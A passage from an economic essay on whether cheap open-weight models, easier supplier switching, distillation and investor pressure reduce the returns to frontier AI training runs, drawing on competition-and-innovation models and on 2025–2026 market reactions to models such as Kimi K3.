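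In the longest exchange, a commenter suggested that China's government might have given up on catching up in AI, and might spend much more if an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier. Taylor answered that a company that was behind might do the same, so the real cause was cheaper training. The commenter replied that open models make training easier for a company but also less profitable, whereas a government cares little about the lost profit. It might believe that the first country to get far enough ahead wins everything, in which case f(y) − f(x) is the wrong measure of what it gains.

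### When harder competition raises research spending

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares a protected monopoly, where only the monopolist can invent, with a competitive industry, where an inventor can charge every firm a royalty. The monopolist gains only P′ − P, its profit after the invention minus its profit before, while an outside inventor can collect all of P′ if the invention cuts costs far enough. Economists now call this difference the replacement effect.

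Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $6 to make. A monopolist charges $8, sells 2 units and earns $4. If an invention cuts the unit cost to $4, the monopolist's profit rises to $9, a gain of $5. In a competitive industry, which sells 4 units at $6, the inventor could charge a royalty of $2 a unit and earn $8. If the cost fell to $2, the monopolist would gain $12 and the inventor $16. The difference between their gains never exceeds the $4 that the monopolist was already earning, so it matters proportionally less as inventions get bigger.

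In Taylor's model the replacement effect disappears. The single seller gains $300 million from z, and a newcomer selling z against a competitor that gave y away would also earn $300 million. Arrow's monopolist gains less because it restricts its sales to keep the price up, but Taylor's customers all buy at any price up to what the model is worth to them. Arrow was also writing about cheaper ways to make an existing product, whereas a frontier model is a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that when the new product is better than the old one, a monopolist can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer who would compete with the old product's seller.

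Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, so his analysis leaves out the monopolist's fear that somebody else will do it first. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace the analysis of this fear to a 1982 paper by Gilbert and Newbery. If a newcomer trained z, the incumbent's revenue from y would fall to nothing and the newcomer would earn $300 million. If the incumbent trained z first and kept the newcomer out, it would earn $600 million. The incumbent would therefore pay up to $600 million for the run, twice as much as the newcomer would. But this holds only if training z first keeps rivals out, and it does not stop anyone from releasing a free model.

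Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) explain in *Competition and Innovation* that harder competition raises research spending when it reduces a firm's profit before an innovation more than its profit afterwards. This never happens with Taylor's single seller, because no free model can reduce revenue from y more than revenue from z. The $2.50 release, for example, reduces revenue from y by $200 million and revenue from z by $300 million.

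When two companies sell equally good models and avoid undercutting each other, a free model that only matches theirs can encourage the next training run. Suppose both companies sell y at $1 a day, and each serves half the customers and earns $150 million. If one of them trains z, the other cuts the price of y to nothing, and the company with z serves everyone at $1 a day and earns $300 million. Training z therefore adds $150 million to its earnings, which is less than the $250 million the run costs. Now suppose that someone releases an open model exactly as good as y. Both companies' profits fall to zero, but a company that trained z alone would still earn $300 million. Training z now adds the full $300 million, so the run goes ahead.

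Aghion and colleagues built this into a model of an industry with two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A leader earns π and a laggard earns nothing. The laggard can catch up through its own research or by copying, which succeeds at a rate a. The leader does no research, because any further step would hand its previous technology to the laggard and leave the gap unchanged. Competition, Δ, runs from ½, when level firms collude and split π between them, to 1, when they undercut each other until neither earns anything. If future profits count as much as present ones, each level firm makes breakthroughs at a rate u and the laggard at a rate v:

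u = √(a² + 2Δπ) − a

v = √(a² + u² + 2π) − a − u

Harder competition raises u, because level firms have less profit to lose and as much to win by getting ahead. The paper calls this the escape-competition effect. Harder competition also lowers v, because a laggard that catches up wins only a share of a less profitable market. This is the Schumpeterian effect, named after Joseph Schumpeter, who thought firms needed some monopoly profit as a reward for innovating. Goldstein and Salib use the same idea to warn that antimonopoly rules for AI could slow innovation, which people who want slower training might see as a point in favor of such rules.

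The two effects can produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Here is the model's result when the leader's profit is half the industry's revenue (π = 0.5) and a = 0.3:

| Competition between level firms | Research by each level firm (u) | Research by the laggard (v) | Time spent level | Steps forward per period, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
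| Full collusion (Δ = 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| In between (Δ = 0.725) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| Undercutting to zero (Δ = 1) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

Harder competition makes level firms break away from each other sooner, so the industry spends more time with one firm behind and discouraged from catching up. The curve can also rise or fall throughout. With these profits, it rises throughout if a is above about 0.47, because easy copying keeps firms close together, where they have the most to gain by escaping competition.

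In these terms, a free model intensifies competition between level firms, which raises their research, but it also shortens any lead they gain, which lowers their research. If a rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while level firms are undercutting each other to zero, u falls from 0.74 to 0.62. The industry still moves slightly faster, at 0.86 steps per period, because its firms are level more often. But that result assumes the leader does no research while ahead, and frontier developers do train while they are ahead.

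Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition by each industry's average profit margin. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%. Since innovation can also affect margins, they checked the result using changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatizations and the European single market, and still found an inverted U.

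Later studies have had mixed results. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen cite support for the inverted U from Switzerland, France and South Africa, but also American data in which competition reduced innovation and Spanish data in which it increased innovation. They judge that the curve has held up reasonably well, and that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. They also repeat an older warning from Dasgupta and Stiglitz that "ex post competition drives out ex ante competition". Where firms must pay a large cost before they can sell anything, as with a frontier training run, the prospect of a price war keeps some of them from entering. The British figures can't show which effect is stronger for OpenAI. Its costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue, which would put it far beyond the competitive end of a curve that peaks at a margin of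 5%.

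## Who could lower the value of models, and by what means

The calculations so far assume that a cheap rival model exists. Somebody has to pay for it or find another way to lower what developers can charge. A government could tax developers' profits or data, but Dukakis wanted a method that needs no government. Private actors could make it easier to switch suppliers, release strong models for free, copy a leading developer's model from its outputs, or pressure developers as their investors and customers.

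### Easier switching

Programmers alone could carry out the plan that Dukakis proposed in *Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*. They would write free libraries, one for every major programming language, that hide the differences between suppliers' APIs (the commands each supplier publishes so that applications can send requests to its models). One such library, litellm, already existed, but it had only about 13,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Django, which does a similar job for databases among other things, had about 80,000. Dukakis suggested publicising and improving litellm.

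In the replies, under the heading *a bet on OpenAI having better models in the future*, he imagined a service that would send each request to the cheapest model able to pass the customer's own tests. If one model had an IQ of 112 and a cheaper one had 110, few tasks would need the extra two points, so even a developer that always kept a narrow lead would earn little from it. His critic guessed that removing all the friction from switching between models would take less than 10% off OpenAI's valuation, and pointed out that rivals already wanted switching to be easy, which was why Anthropic's API was so similar to OpenAI's.

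Companies now provide most of what Dukakis wanted. The marketplace OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. *What Comes After Tokenmaxxing?* advises software developers to design even a first prototype so that it can change suppliers. Another volunteer library would take some evenings to write and would add very little.

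Customers who can switch freely have not become as sensitive to price as Dukakis expected. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share of OpenRouter's traffic about fifteenfold. By their estimates, a small supplier that halved its price would sell about 60% more tokens but take in about a fifth less revenue. They warn that expensive models may have advantages they didn't measure, which would mean customers care more about price than the estimate implies. Even so, easy switching seems to have helped the best new model at least as much as the cheapest one. It shortens the time a developer can earn money from a model, but it also gives developers a reason to train better ones, because a better model can win customers within weeks.

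*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, similarly found that hobbyists moved to cheap models while businesses with critical tasks paid high prices. It concludes that models are not yet a commodity. This helps to reconcile the revenue figures with the popularity of cheap models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five models with the most weekly traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight, but a cheap model can process many tokens without earning much.

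Large companies switch models more slowly, for reasons that a software library cannot remove. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a business that builds on one family of models learns its strengths and failures, and adjusts its instructions and tests to suit. The business would have to learn much of this again if it switched to another family. A developer may charge less at first so that customers build up this experience and stay. In the paper's economic model, customers are harder to keep if they can use that experience with another supplier, so a good set of tests that works with any supplier might weaken lock-in more than a common API does.

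Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, polled 500 executives at large American companies. It found that 27% were completely reliant on their AI supplier and another 47% would see key functions disrupted if the service ended, though 89% believed they could switch. Some companies do switch. In a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 44% of large companies were using Anthropic's models in production, and OpenAI's share of spending had slipped to about 56%. But spending on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all grew strongly, so switching did not reduce total spending.

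Dukakis worried that his plan might speed up the adoption of AI a little, and the extra sales would make up for some of the lost margin. If easier switching pushed the price of a million tokens from $10 to $8 while the running cost stayed at $5, usage would have to rise by two-thirds to make up for all of the lost margin and undo the plan.

### Releasing strong models for free

An open-weight release can cut margins much more sharply, but it costs the model's owner far more. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects), Lambert writes that the cost of training a relevant model has risen from millions of dollars to billions, and that this has begun to push non-profits out.

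Chinese developers have continued to release strong models partly because they have few other ways to reach Western customers. Lambert told Turing Post that several of them had said wealthy American customers would not send their data to a service in China, but might run a downloaded model on their own machines. A developer that releases a model's weights can still sell related services. Alibaba, for instance, charges customers to run its Qwen models on its cloud. Releasing the weights can also lead others to build on the model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

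These motives may not last. Lambert doubts that the Chinese companies have found a better business model than Meta had for Llama, its series of open models, and he expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu to show financial strain if they carry on. Meta once hoped that Llama would become an industry standard, which would make new features easier to add to its products, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Chinese authorities have also discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, according to Sequoia Capital.

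Companies that sell something used alongside models have a different reason to want cheap ones. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) explains that when models become interchangeable, profits move to the applications built on them and the hardware underneath. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI had also signed by the time Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic had not. Axios noted that a company's position tends to depend on how it makes money, and that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

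Nvidia has the money to keep releasing models and is the sponsor best able to lower their value. But it also sells the chips used in frontier training runs, so it has a reason to stop once that training starts to decline. Cheap models could raise its chip sales by leading people to use more AI, or reduce them by leading OpenAI and Anthropic to train less. Lambert thinks Nvidia might withdraw if its free models competed too well with its biggest customers, or if rivals cut into the chip profits that pay for the models. Nvidia might also do so well that it kept its chips and best models for itself.

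A donor who wanted a slowdown would not have that conflict, but would get poor value for money. In the example based on Taylor's model, a free model worth $2.50 a day takes $100 million off the value of the next upgrade, which costs $250 million to train. A donor who spent half that much on the free model would be paying $125 million to remove $100 million of someone else's revenue. More sellers would mean more revenue to remove, and copying could make the free model cheaper. But the donor would have to release a better model every time the developers did, and so would be funding the kind of large training runs it wanted to discourage.

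Lambert thinks a group of customers will eventually pay to train open models instead. A company that relies on these models might pay a tenth of the cost of training one, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. For a $5 billion model, a fiftieth is $100 million. Members could influence features such as the model's size, or get early access. Lambert admits his first instinct is that such a group would fail, because training needs a single focus and the members would want different things. If it succeeded, its members would want each model to be better than the last.

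The history of software also gives little reason to expect free products to halt development. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes how closed-source companies responded to open-source rivals by improving their products and tying them to other services. Unlike a new frontier model, though, a new version of a software product did not usually cost several times as much as the last.

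### Copying by distillation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lowers the cost of making a rival model. A frontier developer pays for failed experiments as well as the final training run. Experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can skip many of them because the stronger model's answers provide examples of good solutions.

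The follower needs little output from the stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, that would cost $40,000. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, which would cost $1 million at the same price. If the follower pays, the stronger model's developer receives this money, but it is tiny compared with the revenue that a close copy could take away.

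The follower still has to train a capable model of its own to learn from those answers, and a small one learns less. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | Score on MATH | Score on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
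| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to produce each token. The smaller models keep most of R1's ability on MATH, a set of competition problems, but lose much more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed severalfold across a wide range of tasks, though by less than the tenfold advantage of the richest developers. Followers also have to let their models learn by trial and error if they want strong reasoning in many settings.

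Developers report large-scale copying. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. In a letter to American lawmakers, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic called the result a "massive subsidy" for America's competitors.

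Anthropic loses money to these copies and wants the government to act, so it benefits if the problem looks large. American agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. But the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved anyone's model, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Sequoia Capital attributes a meaningful share of the Chinese advantage in open models to distillation, along with strong researchers and substantial computing power.

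A follower that relies on distillation stops improving soon after the leader does. Suppose that the leader advances by one unit a month, and that the follower closes its gap at a rate of 20% a month by copying. With no research of its own, the follower settles five months behind. If its own research adds 0.3 units a month, it settles three and a half months behind. Both are within Lambert's estimate for the best open models. Now suppose that the leader stops training:

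| Months after the leader stops | Follower that only copies | Follower with some research of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 units behind | 3.5 units behind |
| 3 | 2.7 behind | 1.2 behind |
| 6 | 1.5 behind | Level |
| 12 | 0.5 behind | 1.8 ahead |

The follower that only copies approaches the leader's last model but never passes it. The follower that also does its own research takes the lead after six months but then advances only 0.3 units a month, less than a third of the old pace. For someone who wants a slowdown, this is better than the usual picture of a race, in which a rival takes over at full speed. How much better depends on the follower's own research, which nobody outside these companies can measure well. A follower could also spend more on research once it had nothing left to copy.

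Besides stopping, the leader can keep its best model from general sale, which gives up revenue but leaves followers with an older one to copy. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public. Sequoia Capital suggests that a leader could sell approved companies the right to train on its models' outputs, perhaps after a delay. That would spread the leader's abilities faster, but the fees would return some of the lost value to the leader and help pay for its next training run.

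### Pressure from investors and customers

Investors could stop a training run more directly than any rival model could, by refusing to pay for it. Some are asking harder questions about returns, including SOC Investment Group, an American shareholder group that has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the group complains that none of these companies has disclosed how much revenue its AI products bring in, or how much they would need to bring in to earn a competitive return. The group mentions that AI may pose existential risks, but its proposals ask for financial reports, which would attract more capital if they showed good returns.

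Professional investors also doubt current levels of AI spending. In a Bank of America survey from November 2026, the share of fund managers who said that companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points. Fifty-two percent expected at least one of the largest infrastructure providers to announce a spending cut within six months. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026) welcomes such doubts because he thinks they will direct money to better uses of AI.

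Other investors defend the spending. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman told his shareholders the same month that markets may underestimate its long-term return, according to 金融界's *Bill Ackman深度拆解AI投资* (2026). The four largest cloud companies had raised their capital expenditure from about $140 billion in 2023 to about $740 billion in 2026, but Ackman argued that much of it was for growth. Data centre buildings, power supplies and cooling can last 30 years or more, and only the servers need replacing every five or six years. An investor who sells shares out of concern about AI may be selling to someone who agrees with Ackman.

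Those with the most influence over OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the most from a slump. The two companies received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). A fund with a large stake in either company would reduce the value of its own shares by campaigning against that company.

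Dukakis hoped that doubt would spread without a campaign. An investor who expects others to stop funding a company later has less reason to fund it now, since the company may run out of money before it makes a profit. Investors could therefore lose confidence suddenly. But if they expect others to keep investing, they have more reason to invest too.

Customers put pressure on developers whenever they try to spend less. Dotan (2026) reported in June that companies were reeling from their spending on tokens, and that this had revived interest in open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Switching saves customers money, so nobody has to pay them to do it. But *State of AI* found some evidence that people use models for many more tasks as they become cheap. Customers also keep the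 expensive models for their hardest problems, which are the ones they would buy a better frontier model to solve.

### Paying for a price collapse

None of these groups is trying to slow frontier training. Prices have fallen so far because companies are competing for customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and finds that competition replaced technology as the main cause around May 2024. Its index of market concentration, which would be 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to a market going from two equal-sized companies to five.

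New models account for most of this fall. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability drops by 71% a year, but suppliers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Buyers pay less because developers train new models that offer more for the money. If developers trained fewer models, one of the main forces pushing prices down would weaken. Cheaper chips and software would still reduce the cost of inference, but a lower cost can raise a developer's margin as easily as lower it.

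People who want a slowdown could try to fund a price collapse themselves, and would then face a free-rider problem. Suppose that 100 foundations each value a six-month delay at $50 million, and that providing free models good enough to cause it would cost $2 billion. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million for a benefit worth $50 million. But a foundation that paid nothing would get the same delay, and none would pay the full $2 billion alone. They could each promise to pay only if enough others did, but they would have to raise the money again for every new generation of models, with no guarantee that the developers would give up before the foundations did.

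Companies can avoid the free-rider problem when they have something else to sell. Nvidia can let everyone use its models for free if some of those users buy its chips, and Alibaba can earn money by hosting Qwen. Both companies need AI use to grow. A person who wrote switching software could afford to give it away because it cost so little to write, but the low cost was also why other people had already written it.

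## Whether cheap open-weight models have deterred investment

In July 2026 people began to argue publicly over whether free models like Nvidia's and Alibaba's discourage other companies from paying for frontier training. On the 16th, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights within eleven days. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, placed K3 third on its intelligence index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

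### The argument over Kimi K3

The day after the announcement, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post that onusoz reproduced. He thought that the accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible) who welcomed K3 had misunderstood it. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he later explained that open and closed models spread AI to users about equally well, but that open ones slow the advance of the frontier. If a free model soon matches every new frontier model, a developer has little time to earn money from its lead and little reason to spend billions on the next training run.

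OpenAI had hired Ball a month earlier to lead a new policy team ahead of its share sale, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. The company would gain if Americans avoided Chinese models, and Ball's post predicted that the Trump administration would discourage their use by creating legal uncertainty. But Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, found the post consistent with what Ball had written before he took the job. The post was also an odd message for people who might soon buy OpenAI's shares.

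Nathan Lambert, who agreed with Ball, used to build open models at Ai2, a non-profit research institute. The two effects he described, less profit to reinvest and lower valuations, match the middle steps of the proposal. He welcomes them in his newsletter, Interconnects, because a slower frontier leaves more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring, and because he doesn't want a few companies to control the technology. However, he still wants American companies to make the best models, and he thinks businesses would gain little from adapting open models if closed ones got too far ahead. His goals therefore require continued investment in frontier training, but at a slower pace.

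Kristian Stout, who works on innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours light regulation, rejected Ball's claim in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He argued that when a product becomes a commodity, its value moves elsewhere and investment can continue. For example, Linux is a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, and companies built Android and much of the cloud computing business on it. He also accused Ball of contradicting himself, arguing that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier ones, and that customers who switch have decided the frontier isn't worth its price.

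Ball's two claims are compatible, though. Customers may value a frontier model highly for years, but its developer can charge for that value only until an equally good free model is released. In the calculation based on Taylor's model, the return on an upgrade fell when the free model came out sooner, even though the upgrade was just as useful.

The Linux example also leaves open who would pay for training. Google can use profits from other products to train a frontier model, but a company that sells software built on K3 has no need to train one. Mowshowitz doubts that a large company could treat frontier models as Google treats Android, because frontier models now cost too much. He also thinks open models speed up frontier development in one way, since everyone can build on them, and he believes this mattered historically. He thinks the loss of reward would probably outweigh this effect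 if developers had to release all their frontier models, but no developer has to do that now.

### What an open model costs to run

Ben Thompson, who writes the subscription newsletter Stratechery, thought the reaction to K3 was overblown. He argued that downloading a model saves its user the cost of research and training, but not the cost of inference. When buyers don't care which model they use, the suppliers with the lowest running costs make the profits.

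He illustrates this with three suppliers of an identical product. Each can make 10 units, and their costs are $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Customers want 25 units at $20, so they need some of the most expensive supplier's output, and the price settles at that supplier's cost. The two cheaper suppliers can charge slightly less, so they sell everything they make.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold at $20 | Profit per unit | Total profit |
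|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

These profits have to cover fixed costs such as training. If each supplier spent $60 on training, A would end up $40 ahead, B would lose $10 and C would lose $60. C would go bankrupt, as Thompson says, and the price would then rise. If customers want one unit fewer for every extra dollar, the price would reach $25 with only A and B left. A would then earn $150 and B $100, enough for each to pay for another training run, so one developer's failure can help to fund the others.

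Suppose that C is still in business and an open-weight model appears that any cloud company can run for $15 a unit. The price falls to $15. A earns $50, B earns nothing, and neither recovers the $60. But if running the open model costs $18 a unit, A still earns $80 and keeps training. The open model stops A from training only if somebody can run it for less than $16 a unit. A could also recover the $60 by selling more, since with enough chips to make 20 units it would earn $100 at a price of $15.

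Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the lowest costs for work of frontier quality, and he doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run. In July the two companies had too few chips to meet demand, so in his view they were charging far more than they would if supply were plentiful. He expects inference revenue to grow much faster than training costs, which would let the companies make up for lower margins through volume. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, likewise considers open models less of a threat than they look, because frontier developers keep making any given level of performance cheaper to run.

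K3's prices support part of this. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. If a model reads nine tokens for each one it writes, a million tokens cost $4.20 on K3 and $7.50 on Sol. That makes K3 44% cheaper, but the saving disappears if it needs 79% more tokens to do the same work. Thompson had heard that K3 used significantly more tokens than Sol. In one word-puzzle test that Mowshowitz cites, K3 cost more to run than Fable.

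Some other open models are much cheaper. Using the same mix of tokens, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) found that the median open frontier model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, but that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less. V4 Flash was not close to the frontier in mid-2026. K3 was, but it was not very cheap. Customers can combine more capable models with cheaper ones. The delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026).

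Tunguz argues that competition speeds up innovation, and notes that OpenAI has halved its inference costs. But competition here gives a developer a reason to make its models cheaper to run, which it can do without paying for a larger training run.

### The market shocks of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about one twenty-seventh of the price. On 27 January Nvidia lost $600 billion of its market value, a record. The following month, the journalist Garrison Lovely warned that DeepSeek could hurt companies that depend on selling models. Dario Amodei had said that DeepSeek's savings were in line with ordinary progress in algorithms. Lovely reasoned that if American developers had already made the same savings, DeepSeek would force down their prices without reducing their costs.

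Investment did not fall. The price of renting an H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, rose sharply after DeepSeek released an earlier model in December, and the rise did not slow after R1. The large technology companies kept their plans to spend more. In the week of the crash, SoftBank was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation near $300 billion, almost twice the valuation in October. This was the opposite of the fall in valuations that Lambert later described. Within weeks, Nvidia's shares were down only 1% for the month.

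Mowshowitz thinks investors misunderstood R1. Many compared the computing cost of a single DeepSeek run with an American company's entire budget. R1 also came out just before several American releases, and within two weeks it was clear that the American developers were still ahead. R1 is therefore a weak test of Ball's claim, which was about a market where free models regularly catch up. In 2025, investors could reasonably treat R1 as an exception.

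Kimi K3 set off another sell-off. South Korean and Taiwanese share indexes closed down more than 6% on 17 July and Japan's fell 4%, as *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) reported. An index of chip makers lost about 10% that week. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quoted Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, as saying that estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth had fallen by a total of $314 billion. The estimates came from outsiders and were not market prices.

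Investors disagreed about what K3 meant for spending. Shares in the Chinese chip maker SMIC rose as much as 5.4% on expectations that developers would buy more hardware as competition between them increased. On 28 July, South Korea's main index, the Kospi, fell more than 10%. Analysts told AP that they blamed competition from Chinese chip makers as well as AI start-ups (*Asian shares slip and South Korea's Kospi index sinks 10%*, 2026). Shares in a Chinese memory-chip company had risen 466% on their first day of trading. South Korea's largest listed companies also make memory chips, so their shares could have fallen even if nobody expected AI spending to decline.

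### Falling token prices

Token prices fell steeply in 2026, but most of the fall may have had little to do with open-weight models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that an index from the data company Silicon Data, which covers many models, had fallen 54% since late May, to under $1 per million tokens. It also reported that an index from the corporate spending platform Ramp had fallen 48% since late February. Both indexes began to fall before Moonshot announced K3.

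Ramp's index covers only what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers cannot directly lower it by switching to an open model. They may even raise it if they move only their easy tasks and keep the expensive ones. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Ramp's finding that just 3.6% of the businesses on its platform used open-source or Chinese models. The threat of open models could still have forced price cuts without many customers leaving. OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and between the start of August and early September the average price paid fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. But the two companies were also competing with each other for customers, and nobody can tell from these figures how much either would have cut prices without open models.

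The average token price can fall even if no supplier cuts its prices. According to Ramp, the most advanced models fell from 53% of usage in early August to 45% by September. If tokens from those models cost $1.50 per million and tokens from others cost 30 cents, this shift alone would lower the average by 10%. Chris Clark of OpenRouter pointed to another cause, which is that AI agents reread much of the same text as they carry out long tasks in many steps. Developers save that text and charge less for reading it again.

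### Cheaper production or lost margin

A fall in price reduces the return on training only if it is larger than the fall in running costs. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Unlike estimates based on token prices alone, this one accounts for the number of tokens a model needs.

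This is the cost to the user, so it includes the developer's margin. But lost margin cannot explain much of a 13-fold fall. If a developer charges $1 for a task that costs 50 cents to run, losing its whole margin to competition only halves the price. For the price to fall 13-fold, to 7.7 cents, the running cost would have to fall at least 6.5-fold, unless the developer sold at a loss. OpenAI's margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, which would have lowered its prices by about 10% if its running costs had stayed the same.

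Developers may have larger margins to lose on new capabilities. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium before competitors and better technology remove it. If running costs fell 32% a quarter throughout, the price would initially halve each quarter relative to running costs, which could cut a developer's margin from 60% to 20% in the first quarter. But running costs might also fall faster at first, which would produce the same pattern without reducing margins.

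Open models can help separate the effect of lower margins on prices from that of cheaper production. Any cloud company can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to the running cost, and most of any later fall should come from cheaper production. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that the prices of open models fell significantly less than prices overall. This difference suggests either that closed developers gave up some margin or that they reduced their running costs faster than the hosts of open models did. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and separated the effect of competition from those of better chips and better algorithms.

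Some developers may also have sold below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. In that case, a developer's return could be worse than its prices suggest, and prices would have to rise if investors stopped covering the losses.

### Customers' spending and the price of chips

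Businesses used more tokens as prices fell in 2026, but Ramp found that their spending on tokens stayed flat in August and September. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. If their staff numbers stayed the same, that would reduce the two companies' business revenue by about 8%. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said that companies could now get much of their work done with fairly cheap models.

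If customers' spending stays flat as prices fall, a developer's margin depends on its running costs. A customer who buys 100 million tokens at $1 per million spends $100. If each million costs 50 cents to run, the developer keeps $50. If the price then falls 48% and the customer still spends $100, the customer gets about 192 million tokens. At the old running cost, the developer would spend about $96 on inference and keep about $4. If its running cost per token also fell 48%, it would still keep $50.

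Ramp's customers are only part of the market, and Anthropic's revenue was still rising. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. If an analyst's estimate of $5.4 billion for July is right, revenue averaged about $5.8 billion a month in August and September. That is much slower growth than earlier in the year.

Chips became more expensive to rent over the same period, but a chip can also produce more tokens than before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power handled about 77% more of this work. If its rent had risen by 20%, the same work would still have cost about a third less. Chip rents and AI prices alone therefore do not establish what Phillips (2026) wrote in November in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*,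 that the cost of providing AI was rising above what companies could charge for it and that the gap was widening.

The increase in capacity also helps to explain why token prices fell while chips were scarce. Thompson had expected the shortage to keep prices high, but developers got more tokens out of the chips they had. Rising chip rents suggest that demand for chips remained strong. A sharp cut in training would have reduced that demand and tended to lower rents, though growing demand for inference could have offset the effect of a smaller cut.

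### The autumn share falls

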